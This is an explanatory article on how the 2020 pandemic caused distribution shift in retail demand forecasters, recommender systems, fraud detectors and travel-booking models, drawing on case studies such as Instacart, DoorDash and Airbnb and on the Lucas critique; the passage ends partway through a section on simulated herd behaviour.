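# How the COVID-19 shock broke models trained on human behavioral data

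## Before March 2020: what models of human behavior assumed

Shops, streaming services and banks use statistical models to predict how much bread people will buy next Tuesday, which film they will want to watch, or whether the person paying with a card is its owner. The models learn from behavioral data, which are records of what people did, such as purchases, clicks, payments and bookings. In spring 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic and the government measures against it took only days to change what people bought and watched, and many models that had worked for years began to make large errors.

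The failures matter beyond the companies that suffered them because they tested the very common practice of inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who did not eat in restaurants in April 2020 may still have liked them. Whether anyone could tell from purchase records alone depends on assumptions that modelers had made long before.

### Three systems that learn from behavior

A retailer's demand forecaster predicts how many units of each product each store will sell over the coming days or weeks. Orders, delivery routes, staff schedules and the amount of food a store throws away all depend on these numbers, as Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018), in *Retail forecasting*, explain. The inputs are past sales plus facts about each day, such as the weekday, the season, holidays, prices and promotions. *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (2020)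 treats the task as estimating a conditional probability, which in words is

P(future sales | past sales, past and future calendar and prices).

Training adjusts the model's parameters until, across many past dates, it gives high probability to the sales that followed. In *DeepAR*, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) at Amazon trained one neural network on many related sales series at once and improved accuracy by around 15% over the best earlier methods. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* gave contestants 42,840 series of Walmart sales, with prices, promotions and events such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, and asked for forecasts 28 days ahead. The series ran from February 2011 to April 2016, according to *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023).

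Sales are an imperfect measure of demand, though. When a product is out of stock, the till records zero sales, however many people wanted to buy it. Fildes and colleagues list such stock-outs among the persistent data problems in forecasting.

A recommender system predicts the missing entries in a table of people's ratings. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes an early one for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups whose readers faced far more articles than they could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. The table has a column for each reader and a row for each article, and most of its cells are empty. The system fills them using other people's ratings and ignores the text of the article, a method called collaborative filtering. In the paper's example, Ken's past ratings correlate perfectly with Meg's, negatively with Lee's and not at all with Nan's. Meg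 liked a new article and Lee disliked it, so an average weighted by those correlations gives Ken a high predicted score. Nan's predicted score is lower, 3.75, because she had partly agreed with Lee in the past.

The method predicted people's ratings imperfectly, but better than a plain average of everyone's ratings did. *The GroupLens Research Project* (Konstan, 2001) reported a seven-week trial with 250 users. In a humor group, the personal predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings people then gave, compared with 0.49 for the average. For recipes, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.05.

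Most people do not rate things, so many recommenders work from behavior alone. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes one for television, built from viewing records. It guesses each user's preference for each show as 1 if the user ever watched it and 0 if not. The confidence in that guess is 1 + 40r, where r is the number of viewings and 40 is a constant that gave good results in the paper's tests. The algorithm then finds a short list of numbers for every user and every show, so that multiplying a user's list by a show's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results comes as close as possible to the guess. It gives more weight to errors on high-confidence guesses. It recommends the shows with the highest totals.

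A fraud detector assigns a risk score to a payment. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft system whose score estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, based on inputs that include the product, the amount and the type of device. The system then approves the payment, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer, typically within 20 to 1,000 milliseconds. It learns from past payments whose status later became clear, often through a chargeback, in which the real cardholder disputes the payment with the bank.

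Other detectors need no such labels and score how unusual a payment is. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at the travel site Booking.com note that models trained on labels often do better in industry. They also warn that an outlier is not necessarily a fraud, since honest customers do new things too. Both kinds of detector use past behavior to define what is normal.

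### The shared assumption

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome: a day's calendar and prices and the units sold, a user and a show and whether the user watches it, a payment's features and whether it is fraudulent. Training selects the rule that makes the smallest average error over past pairs of X and Y. Nothing guarantees a similar error on new pairs unless they come from the same distribution:

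P_use(X, Y) = P_train(X, Y).

*Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010), a survey of methods for changing data, describes stability as the most common assumption about the near future and one that designers rarely state. The builders of GroupLens did state it. Resnick and colleagues expected preferences for most kinds of articles to be "fairly stable over time", and Konstan's slides listed "assume stable tastes" among the steps of the method.

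Any breach of the equation is a distribution shift. Because P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), the breach can lie in either factor, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) collects the standard definitions:

- Covariate shift: P_use(X) ≠ P_train(X), while P_use(Y|X) = P_train(Y|X). The mix of inputs changes and the link from input to outcome does not.
- Concept drift: P_use(Y|X) ≠ P_train(Y|X). The same input now leads to a different outcome. (Some authors use the term for any change at all.)

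Suppose a grocery has 100 regular customers, 80 living alone and 20 with families. A person living alone buys one loaf a week and a family buys three, so the shop sells 140 loaves. If new housing nearby changes the mix to 50 and 50, sales rise to 200, but each kind of household buys what it always did. This is covariate shift, and a model that takes household type as an input will still forecast correctly. An example of concept drift would be the bakery across the street closing while the mix stays at 80 and 20, so that people living alone now buy two loaves at the grocery and families buy five. Sales reach 260, but the model still predicts 140 because none of its inputs has changed.

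Covariate shift is the milder problem only when the new inputs resemble some of the old ones. If no family had ever shopped at the grocery, the model's figure for families would be a guess. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that in such cases the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) is not well defined, so no one can determine from the data how much of the problem is concept drift. Concept drift is worse because, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between input and outcome. Recovery takes another round of learning, possibly with new labeled examples.

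Which of the two types a change belongs to also depends on what the modeler chose to record. If the grocery's model had included an input for "bakery open", the closure would have been a change in X, though one with no precedent in the data. The same problem arises in lending. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a borrower whose risk changes when the loan's interest rate changes. The borrower's own file may look the same as before.

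### What a recorded choice leaves out

Bread sales nearly doubled in the example without anyone liking bread more. To see how that can happen, it helps to split a choice into parts. A person has preferences, meaning a ranking of the options open to them given what they believe about those options. They have beliefs about price, quality, safety and what is on offer. And they face constraints, which remove options or make them more costly. Roughly:

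choice = the option that ranks highest, given the person's beliefs, among those the constraints allow.

Behavioral data record what a person chose, but not the preferences, beliefs and constraints behind the choice. A shopper who buys margarine may like it better than butter, may think butter is unhealthy, or may have found the butter sold out, and the sales record is the same in each case. Economists call a preference inferred from choices, rather than from what people say, a revealed preference. The inference is sound if beliefs and constraints are known or at least constant. From the choices alone, many combinations of preferences, beliefs and constraints fit equally well, and more records of the same kind do not separate them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its observed behavior, has the same problem.

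Hu and colleagues acknowledged that behavior is an imperfect guide to preference. A user who did not watch a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been busy when it aired. A purchase may be a gift. A television may be on while the viewer is asleep, or still tuned to the channel of the previous program. They used a confidence score that rises with repeated viewing, because one viewing proves little but a recurring one more likely reflects the viewer's opinion. One viewing gives a confidence of 41, and ten give 401.

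Repeated observations remove the effect of accidents, but not of a lasting belief or constraint. If butter is too expensive for a household every week for a year, the formula assigns a steadily higher probability to the household liking margarine. In ordinary times this error hardly affects the forecast, because the price of butter will probably be much the same next week and the household will buy margarine again. Nobody has a reason to notice that the model's explanation is wrong while it predicts well.

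### The Lucas critique

Economists had met this problem decades earlier, in models of whole economies. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way governments used such models to compare policies. The models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policies and other outside forces, ε random shocks, and θ a set of parameters that economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a new tax, one changed x and kept θ. But θ summarizes the decision rules of households and firms, Lucas argued, and those rules are the best responses of people to the situation they expect to face. Change the situation and people will re-optimize. So θ changes too, and a relation that held under the old regime need not hold under the new one.

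In one of his examples, households spend in proportion to the income they expect over the long run. An equation that predicts spending from a weighted average of this year's and earlier years' income will fit the data very well. If the government then announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, households raise their spending by the full amount at once. The equation instead predicts a slow climb, because its weights are suited to income changes that might not last.

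Lucas also calculated the size of the error for an investment tax credit. Economists had estimated its effect by treating it as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to make its purchases sooner. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, he found that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is, on average, off for five years and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. The same credit has different effects depending on how long firms believe it will last, and the investment data don't record those beliefs.

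The remedy was to model how θ depends on the regime instead of treating it as fixed. Lucas wrote it as θ(λ), where λ describes the rules that govern policy and other shocks. He expected the parameters underlying these shifting relations, such as technology and people's tastes for working today rather than tomorrow, to be reasonably stable. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* was an early attempt to apply the idea to two existing models of the US economy, by letting people's expectations respond when policy changed.

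For the grocery, the remedy would mean modeling how much bread households want and where they can buy it, instead of how much they usually buy at this shop. Such a model could predict the effect of the closure in advance. But it would need data that the till does not collect, and it would assume that the appetite for bread stays the same, which till records could not confirm. Lucas himself thought responses become predictable when people understand the new rules and the modeler shares their view of them; after an unannounced change that followed no pattern, he thought the new θ would be "econometrically unpredictable". Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, also credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the strategy Lucas and his colleague Sargent proposed is open to Lucas's own critique.

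### Why retraining seemed enough

Lucas observed that working forecasters used a simpler remedy. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted each forecast up or down by the average of its recent errors. This amounts to assuming that the model's parameters, θ, drift in small random steps, so old observations should get little weight. He granted that the practice gave good short-term forecasts, and that his critique only occasionally mattered for them.

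Machine learning practitioners developed much the same habit, though they knew that behavior changes. Žliobaitė sorts these changes by how they unfold over time, using the example of a newspaper reader called Kate. Her interest in property news grows gradually as she comes closer to buying a flat. Her interest in the lives of racing drivers comes and goes with the races, though not on fixed days. She turns suddenly to meat prices in New Zealand when she has to write an article about them. Even a seasonal change can count as drift if nobody knows when it will begin, as with the summer peak in ice cream sales, which depends on the weather.

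Companies had a routine way to handle each of these. For slow change, they retrained on a moving training window, the span of past data from which the model learns. Tax and colleagues note that online retailers have the computing power to do so daily. The window already included seasons and holidays; the Walmart series, for example, cover five Christmases. Abrupt changes were mostly narrow, and often somebody knew the cause. A promotion can change customers' behavior overnight, as Mao and colleagues remark, but the company running it knows the date. A workshop talk by Robert Fildes lists World Cup matches that affect beer sales and Black Friday offers that take sales from Christmas. In such cases, companies often let experts adjust the statistical forecast by hand, which adds value, though inconsistently, according to Lancaster University's *Black Friday, Cyber Monday and Christmas sales*.

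Recommender systems had less protection against changing preferences. Konstan said in 2001 that they might let old ratings expire but did little to detect a change in preference, such as when a customer drinks different wines in hot and cold weather. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, later reported that modeling drift over time improved accuracy.

All of this relies on change being slow, familiar, or small enough for a person to correct. In their review, Fildes and colleagues found that standard time series models of total retail sales did well when economic conditions were relatively stable. Some researchers claimed that neural networks did better in volatile periods, but Fildes and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the networks had fitted chance patterns in the past data. The five years of Walmart data contain no recession.

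Lucas had also noted that tracking fails even over the short term when a change makes θ jump at once. His example was an income tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary. People keep spending much as before out of a smaller disposable income, so forecasts go wrong immediately. Retraining on a moving window adjusts to such a jump only as new data replace old data. Suppose weekly demand for a product doubles overnight from 100 to 200, and the forecast is the average of the past 52 weeks. Four weeks later the forecast has risen to only about 108. A shorter window reacts faster, but it gives noisier estimates and may no longer include last Christmas. Fraud models have a further delay, since the chargebacks that show which of the new payments were fraudulent can take weeks or months to arrive.

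## March to June 2020: grocery, retail and travel forecasts fail

In less than a week at the end of February 2020, products related to COVID-19 filled the top ten search terms on Amazon in several countries, displacing phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. The searches peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. By the week of April 12 to 18, the top ten terms on Amazon.com were all for paper goods, masks or disinfectants. Heaven reported this turnover in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (MIT Technology Review, May 2020), along with several automated systems that had stopped working properly.

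Many of the early accounts came from companies that sold help with such problems. The search figures came from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising. Another consultancy, Pactera Edge, told Heaven that "automation is in tailspin". It cited a supplier of sauces and condiments to retailers in India, whose inventory system failed when bulk orders came in because the system's training data contained no similar spike. None of the companies gave an error figure. Others said their systems still just about worked with some manual correction, and Featurespace, which makes fraud-detection software, had seen little damage.

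Nozzle observed that delivery times had become one of the best predictors of whether a person who clicked on an ad would buy the product. An advertising algorithm without that input would have the same data about a shopper and product as in January, but the outcome would be different. The grocery's model had the same problem when the bakery closed. Amazon had also favored sellers who used its warehouses, but now appeared to promote sellers who handled their own deliveries, to relieve those warehouses. This may have caused some of the change in what people bought.

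### Panic buying

*Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) measured panic buying with data from 17,093 British households that scanned the barcodes of the groceries and household goods they brought home. Spending on staples such as pasta, rice and canned goods peaked on March 14, 2020, nine days before the national lockdown, at over 80% more than on the same day in 2019. Spending on household supplies such as soap and toilet tissue also peaked that day, at nearly 75% more than a year earlier.

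Scanner data suggest that a great many people each bought slightly more than usual, though press reports blamed a small number of greedy shoppers. Demand rose by more than 25% in 30 of the 138 product categories. In those 30, more frequent purchases accounted for an average of 70% of the increase, mostly because more households than normal bought the product once in the four weeks before lockdown. A retailer looking for suspiciously large baskets would therefore probably have missed most of the increase. A limit of two units per shopping trip would have reduced the average increase in these categories only from 44% to 34%.

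Purchases of household supplies fell back to roughly their 2019 level when lockdown began. Fresh food purchases had risen more gradually, and they stayed high during lockdown because restaurants were shut and people were eating at home. The same households were stockpiling and replacing restaurant meals in the same weeks. Neither requires a change in preferences. People stockpiled because they had come to expect shortages, and they bought more fresh food because they could no longer eat out. Retailers therefore needed to cut their next order of household supplies but keep fresh food orders high. A forecaster that treated the March rise in toilet tissue as permanent would have ordered far too much for April.

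Shelves could empty even where the forecast was good, because grocers lacked the capacity to restock them fast enough. Georgia Tech's *COVID-19 and Grocery Supply Chains* (2020) explained that grocers had chosen their warehouse equipment, staff and loading docks to suit steady weekly deliveries.

Empty shelves then distorted the data for the next round of training. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) recommends estimating what customers would have bought from the rate of sales, combined with a model of how customers choose among products. If a shop sells 40 packs an hour and runs out after three hours of a ten-hour day, the till records 120 sales, but the estimated demand is 400. The simple version of this correction assumes that customers would have kept buying at the same rate all day, which is doubtful when people are rushing to get there first.

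Other errors came from changes in who was shopping and how. Adulyasak and colleagues write that online grocery customers before the pandemic were mostly city dwellers comfortable with technology. A much broader public then began buying groceries online, an example of covariate shift. Models trained on the earlier customers had little basis for predicting what the new ones would buy. In physical stores, people made fewer trips and bought more each time. A model that selects promotions by their effect on basket size could attribute the increase to whatever promotion was running and recommend repeating it.

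Retailers rarely publish their forecast errors, so the damage is hard to quantify. e2open, which sells supply chain software, reported that weekly forecast error rose sharply at the start of the pandemic among the companies it studied. By contrast, *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) compared sales forecasts for popular items in Bosnia and Herzegovina in the year before the pandemic and in its first 12 months, and found that accuracy barely changed and even improved slightly. The paper attributes this mostly to the longer sales history. But a 12-month average can hide several weeks of very large errors, and the test left out less popular items, which are usually harder to forecast.

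### Instacart's missing groceries

Instacart, a North American delivery service, published more figures than most companies. Its customers order groceries through an app, and a worker called a shopper collects them from a store. Instacart does not control the stock, so it relies on a model that estimates the probability that a shopper will find each product in each store. The model learns mostly from shoppers marking past items as "found" or "not found".

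In mid-March 2020 this stopped working well. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported in Fortune that a metric of how many items shoppers found had fallen from 93% to 61%. By June 9 it had recovered to about 85%. People often repeat these numbers as the accuracy of the model, and Vanian's article also uses the word. The company's technology chief, Mark Schaaf, described something different in Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*: a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. That is close to the fall Vanian reported, and it suggests that the metric was roughly

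found rate = items found / items ordered.

The found rate mixes the availability of items with the model's errors. Suppose customers order 100 items, each with a 60% chance of being in the store. Shoppers will find about 60 of them whether the model correctly put the chance at 60% and the app offered the items anyway, or the model badly overestimated it at 93%. The found rate also misses the opposite error, in which the model gives a low probability to an item that is on the shelf and the app hides it. Nobody orders the hidden item, so the error goes undetected.

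Instacart's model probably did get much worse, though the 32-point fall does not measure by how much. Rao, the company's machine learning director, called the episode "a shock to the system", and Instacart later wrote that its model had struggled to keep pace with the stores, leaving a larger gap between predicted and actual availability. The recovery to 85% is also hard to interpret. While its engineers were retraining the model, Instacart began to remove out-of-stock items from search results, put warning badges on others, and apply the purchase limits of more than 350 retailers in its app. Stores were also restocking. Each of these changes could have raised the found rate even if the model's predictions had not improved.

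The filtering also kept some demand out of the purchase records, as a stock-out does. Schaaf said that people who searched for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any because the app had hidden it.

### How much of the past to keep

Both accounts of Instacart's repair describe a shorter training window and more frequent predictions, but their figures differ. According to Vanian, the company cut its training data from several weeks to at most ten days and recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three. In Schaaf's account for Instacart, the window shrank from 30 days to one week or even three days, and the update rate doubled to once every 60 minutes, which implies every two hours before. According to a later Instacart post, the old system ran every two to four hours, so both accounts may be right about different times or different parts of the system.

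Rao explained the shorter window as a trade between the volume of data and its freshness. A simplified version, in which the prediction is just the share of past visits when shoppers found the item, shows what is at stake. With n independent visits and a true probability p, the typical sampling error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If shoppers look for an item four times a day and normally find it 90% of the time, a 30-day average covers 120 visits and has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. A three-day average covers only 12 visits and has an error of about 9 points, so the longer window is better in normal times. But if the probability of finding the item fell to 50% three days ago, the 30-day average would still be 86%, which is 36 points too high. The three-day average would be correct on average, with a sampling error of about 14 points.

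The short window is useless for rarely ordered items because it may contain no visits. Instacart's later model therefore varies the window by item, using the most local and recent sample that is large enough. That may be seven days at one store for bananas, or 180 days across the whole country for an obscure product. A second component estimates how far data from the past half-day to 30 days deviate from that baseline, and a third uses the latest observation of the item.

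Instacart also found a way to react without retraining its model. The app shows an item only if its predicted probability of being in stock exceeds a threshold, and Instacart made the thresholds adjustable by retailer, location and product category. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, immediately hides items with probabilities between those values. Customers see a smaller selection but get more of what they order. This mattered to Instacart because customers who received complete orders were twice as likely to return as those missing a large share of their items. But changing the threshold doesn't correct a wrong prediction. If toilet paper is sold out and the model still gives it a probability of 0.9, the app still shows it at a threshold of 0.8.

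A common response was to rely on a shorter window of recent data. Worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns began, and Google changed the traffic predictions in Google Maps to favor data from the previous two to four weeks over older data. DoorDash, an American restaurant delivery company, took the opposite approach.

DoorDash forecasts orders for each region and half-hour to decide how many drivers it needs. Its model had learned that people tend to eat out more from March to May. When restaurants closed their dining rooms, it severely underpredicted demand, according to Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*. Too few drivers make deliveries late and too many leave drivers without work, so the company penalizes the two errors at different rates:

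- a × (forecast − demand) when the forecast is too high;
- (1 − a) × (demand − forecast) when it is too low.

With a = 0.3, the penalty for underpredicting by one order is more than twice the penalty for overpredicting by one, so the best forecast exceeds demand 70% of the time. DoorDash measures the share of orders that fall in regions and half-hours where the model overpredicted demand, and checks whether that share stays within a chosen range. In a three-week test, the share stayed in range 67% of the time with the old model and 95% of the time with a retrained one.

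Cai, then an intern at the company, had expected old data to make the forecasts worse. He tried using less data from before the pandemic, then less from its volatile first phase, but neither change helped and some versions did worse. Extending the window from eight weeks to a full year improved the forecasts significantly. He thinks the model generalized better from more data, even if some of it was out of date. The choice of inputs probably mattered as well. The model receives recent demand, such as the number of orders three days earlier, so it can learn from a long history how demand changes from week to week and still base its forecasts on current levels. Demand had also become more predictable by the time of his experiments, whereas Instacart shortened its window while the stock on shelves was changing daily.

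Besides the longer window, the 95% reflects Cai's changes to the model's target and several inputs, such as replacing the raw date with the day of the week. The old model had partly recovered by itself before the test, so it probably did worse than 67% in the spring.

### Travel

Some airlines price add-ons such as seat selection with a model that predicts whether a given customer will buy. In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied such a model at a large international airline, trained on data from March to December 2019. Its performance fell from 75% in training to 50% in use. The measure, according to a chart caption, is AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer, so random guessing would achieve 50%.

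The airline had tested the model thoroughly beforehand by repeatedly training it on most of the data and checking it on the rest. All the data came from the same period, so these tests could not measure how well the model would work in a different one.

Fewer purchases overall would not explain the drop, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every customer became half as likely to buy, that order would stay the same. A change in the mix of customers could lower AUC, however, so the drop does not prove concept drift. Suppose families often pay for seats and people flying alone rarely do. If nearly everyone flies alone, the model has little basis for ranking customers, and its AUC falls toward 50% even though each kind of customer behaves as before.

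All five customer and trip features the researchers examined had shifted. People booked closer to departure, flew alone more often, and bought more one-way tickets. Recorded lengths of stay moved toward zero, partly because one-way tickets are coded as zero. Flights became shorter, which the paper attributes to the airline operating shorter routes, so this change reflects the flights available as much as travelers' preferences.

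Garg and colleagues used two methods to find out which customers had changed. One of them, subset scanning, looks for covariate shift. It estimates the distribution of each feature from bookings between March 2019 and February 2020, then gives every new value a p-value, a measure of how unusual it would have been in that period. If nothing has changed, about 5% of the values should have a p-value below 0.05. The algorithm searches for the group of bookings and features with the greatest excess of low p-values. It needs no training data from after the shock and no record of who bought what, but it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X).

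Causal forests look for concept drift. They treat the pandemic like a medical treatment and estimate, for customers with features x,

τ(x) = E[Y | X = x, pandemic] − E[Y | X = x, before],

where Y is 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise. This takes purchase records from both periods. The researchers trained on data up to August 2020, six months into the pandemic, and tested on September. A company that needs to know in March whether its model still works cannot wait that long. They proposed running the scan continuously and training causal forests once it had flagged enough unusual bookings, but did not test the combination.

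Both methods found shifts in the airline's data, but a simulation in the same paper gives reason for caution about the second, causal forests. When the researchers changed the rate at which simulated customers arrived, causal forests flagged about 23% of them as more likely to buy. The researchers count this as a success, but they describe no change in how customers choose, so some of the apparent concept drift may be an artifact. In the real data, τ(x) also combines the effects of everything that changed in March 2020, from canceled flights to fear of infection, so it can show that similar customers bought differently but not why. Deepair, a pricing software company that employs one of the researchers, funded the academic work.

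Forecasts at Airbnb, the short-term rental company, failed because the usual gap between booking and travel changed. Suppose guests book 1,000 nights today and normally take 300 of them within a month. If they instead take 600 within a month, a forecast based on the old share will be half the actual number, even though total bookings have not changed. In spring 2020 both total bookings and that share were changing, and cancellations had become unpredictable too. Katz's *What COVID did to our forecasting models* reports a later test of how well one model predicted the mix of short and long waits between booking and travel from July 2020 to March 2021. Its 80% prediction intervals, which should have contained the outcome 80% of the time, did so about 54% of the time.

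When Airbnb forecast bookings for individual destinations with little data of their own, its model also used data from places that had behaved similarly in the past. After the shock, some of these places recovered quickly and others stayed flat for months, so the model pulled their forecasts toward an average that fit none of them. Katz recounts in *How we knew COVID was over* that the team first refitted the same model to newer data, but the error stayed at about three times its pre-pandemic level and the estimates swung from quarter to quarter. The team then changed the model to use data from neighboring destinations and from those recovering in a similar way, which cut the error by a little over half compared with refitting.

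## 2020 to 2022: recommenders trained on earlier tastes

Airbnb's forecasts went wrong partly because its model used data from some destinations to forecast others that had behaved similarly before the pandemic. Collaborative filtering similarly recommends items to a user based on the choices of people who chose alike in the past. In spring 2020 this could fail in several ways at once. Long-standing users wanted different things, new users had no past choices to compare, and many items were closed or sold out. Even when users had long histories and every item was available, people who used to choose alike might no longer do so.

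### Changed routines and missing histories

Music offers a direct measurement of how far existing users moved. Kim, Askin and Evans (2023), in *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration*, analyzed the listening histories of 44,794 users of the streaming service Deezer in nine countries, from January 2018 to December 2020. They assigned every song a list of numbers, or vector, so that songs people play in similar sequences get similar vectors. Averaging over the songs a user played in a month gives that user's taste for the month, and the researchers tracked

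exploration = 1 − cos(this month's vector, vector for the previous six months).

This is close to 0 for a listener who repeats the usual songs and close to 1 for one who switches to very different music.

Exploration jumped in March and April 2020, and again after many countries reopened in May and June. To check whether lockdowns caused the first jump, Kim and colleagues compared South Africa, which began a strict national lockdown on March 26, with Australia, where listeners had similar tastes but restrictions were milder. Exploration rose by 0.023 more in South Africa than in Australia, a modest average difference on this scale. This result does not measure how well Deezer's recommender performed during this period.

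Listeners also explored more when they traveled, and their listening moved toward the taste of the place they visited. When a Londoner visits Rio, a recommender can draw on the listening of people who live there, but in March 2020 hardly any users had a history of listening under lockdown for it to draw on.

*Personalised Recommendation Systems and the Impact of COVID-19* (Abdulrahman and Viktor, 2020), a position paper without experiments, describes customers who switched from things they wanted to things they needed, and office workers who replaced formal clothes with loungewear. A system that had learned a customer's taste in suits would keep recommending them to someone who may still have liked them but had nowhere to wear them.

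The paper focuses more on first-time online shoppers. In Canada, customers aged 73 and over made up only 5% of online shoppers in 2019. During the pandemic, 45% of people aged 75 and over said they had turned to online shopping. Older customers also often have unusual tastes, so it may be hard to match them with other customers even after they have bought a few things.

Streaming services had a similar influx. Netflix added over 15 million subscribers in the first quarter of 2020, compared with 9.6 million a year earlier, according to ABI Research's *As Expected, Streaming and SVOD up During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The television recommender of Hu and colleagues cannot rank shows for a new subscriber who has watched nothing, because that person's estimated preference for every show is 0. Many newer methods cannot even handle a user who is missing from the training data, as Schnabel, Wan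 and Yang (2022) point out in *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice*.

Some systems show new users a standard list. If that list was made up of bestsellers, in April 2020 it was mostly masks and disinfectant. Whatever new users bought under lockdown became the only record of their taste.

### Closed restaurants

*Dynamic recommendation algorithms for a COVID-19 restrictions scenario in the restaurant industry* (Glukhov, Derevitskii and colleagues, 2023) compared customer feedback on restaurants in several countries before and during the restrictions. Both the number of reviews and the average rating changed. All the leading collaborative filtering algorithms tested on these data did significantly worse during the restrictions.

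Two repairs helped. One was to train the recommender on a moving window of data. The other left the recommender unchanged and used a separate classifier to help remove closed restaurants from its final recommendations.

The second repair doesn't require a new estimate of anyone's taste. If four of ten recommended restaurants have shut, at most six recommendations can lead to a meal, even if the diner would have liked all ten. Some of the decline therefore probably came from closures rather than changes in taste. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that external factors can also lower ratings, so a low rating may not reflect a change in taste either. A diner who gives three stars to a lukewarm takeaway from a favorite restaurant may still want to eat there when it reopens.

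### News readers in Austria

Accuracy went up in one Austrian study. In *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022) used click records from the newspaper *Der Standard* to train BERT4Rec, a neural network that learns to predict missing items in a sequence of clicks. They trained it separately on one week before the pandemic and one week from each of three waves of infection in Austria.

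| Week | Hit rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Keyword overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 7–13, 2019 | 0.277 | 0.168 | 0.006 |
| March 22–28, 2020 | 0.374 | 0.241 | 0.080 |
| November 7–13, 2020 | 0.379 | 0.251 | 0.017 |
| March 26–April 1, 2021 | 0.382 | 0.258 | 0.014 |

The hit rate is the share of test cases in which the article the reader clicked was among the model's top ten. The mean reciprocal rank also depends on where the clicked article ranked, with a score of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth and 0 for anything lower. Keyword overlap measures how alike the ten recommended articles were. For each pair of articles, it is the number of keywords they share divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two combined, so a higher figure means less topical diversity.

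These results do not contradict the restaurant study, because each model was trained on 80% of a week's data and tested on another 10% from the same week. Kolb and colleagues did not test the November 2019 model on clicks from March 2020. Their figures show how predictable readers were within each week for a model already trained on that week's news.

Readers may have become more predictable because more of them were reading the same articles. Between the first two of these weeks, the number of sessions rose by about 60%, while the number of articles in the data fell from 50,132 to 41,607. Average clicks per article rose from 173 to 290, which also gave the model more data on each article. Shared topics can't be the whole explanation, because by November 2020 keyword overlap had fallen to about a fifth of its March level while accuracy was slightly higher. But clicks per article were still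 at 277.

Kolb and colleagues interpret the greater overlap as a filter bubble, meaning that the recommender narrowed what readers would see. But the newspaper itself was publishing far more about one subject. Its most frequent keyword was "Auto" (car) before the pandemic and "Coronavirus" during the first wave. Ten articles picked at random in March 2020 would probably have shared more keywords than ten picked at random in November 2019. Without a comparison to such random samples, nobody can say how much of the narrowing came from the algorithm, the editors or the readers.

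### A simulated pandemic

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *NEST*, simulated how collaborative filtering performs when a pandemic-like event changes the needs of a whole population. Performance fell when the event began. Users' choices then converged, which the researchers call herding, and the recommendations favored popular items more.

The same researchers set out the mechanism in *Evaluation of Herd Behavior Caused by Population-scale Concept Drift in Collaborative Filtering* (2022). They assume that two forces drive a choice. One is the person's own needs, which they expect to change gradually in normal times. The other is imitation, which can spread quickly, and their example is the rush for toilet paper. For the needs, they draw on Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory that ranks human needs from food and water upward. A crisis can push many people toward the same basic needs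 at once, and imitation then pushes them further. The experiment runs as follows:

1. For ten rounds, 1,000 simulated users rate 1,000 items according to their own needs.
2. The event begins, and in each new round it changes a further 10% of the ratings, in both the training and the test data.
3. In every round, an algorithm links users with very similar ratings and sorts them into communities, so that most links fall within a community and few between communities.
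4. The researchers run 16 recommenders, including simple ones such as "show everyone the most popular items", and measure how accurate and how varied their recommendations are.

Before the event there were between 90 and 100 communities. Just after it began, the number jumped to 122. It then fell steeply, to 10 communities averaging 100 users each by the last round. Accuracy was broadly lower when there were more communities.

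A smaller example shows why the number rises before it falls. Suppose a shop's customers are either cyclists, who buy bicycle parts, or bakers, who buy flour. A crisis then reaches half of each group, and that half buys masks instead. The recommender now has to tell apart four kinds of customer rather than two: cyclists who buy bicycle parts, cyclists who buy masks, bakers who buy flour and bakers who buy masks. Two people who were both cyclists last month may no longer want the same thing. Once the crisis has reached everyone, all the customers buy masks, so only one kind is left and a list of bestsellers is enough to predict the next purchase.

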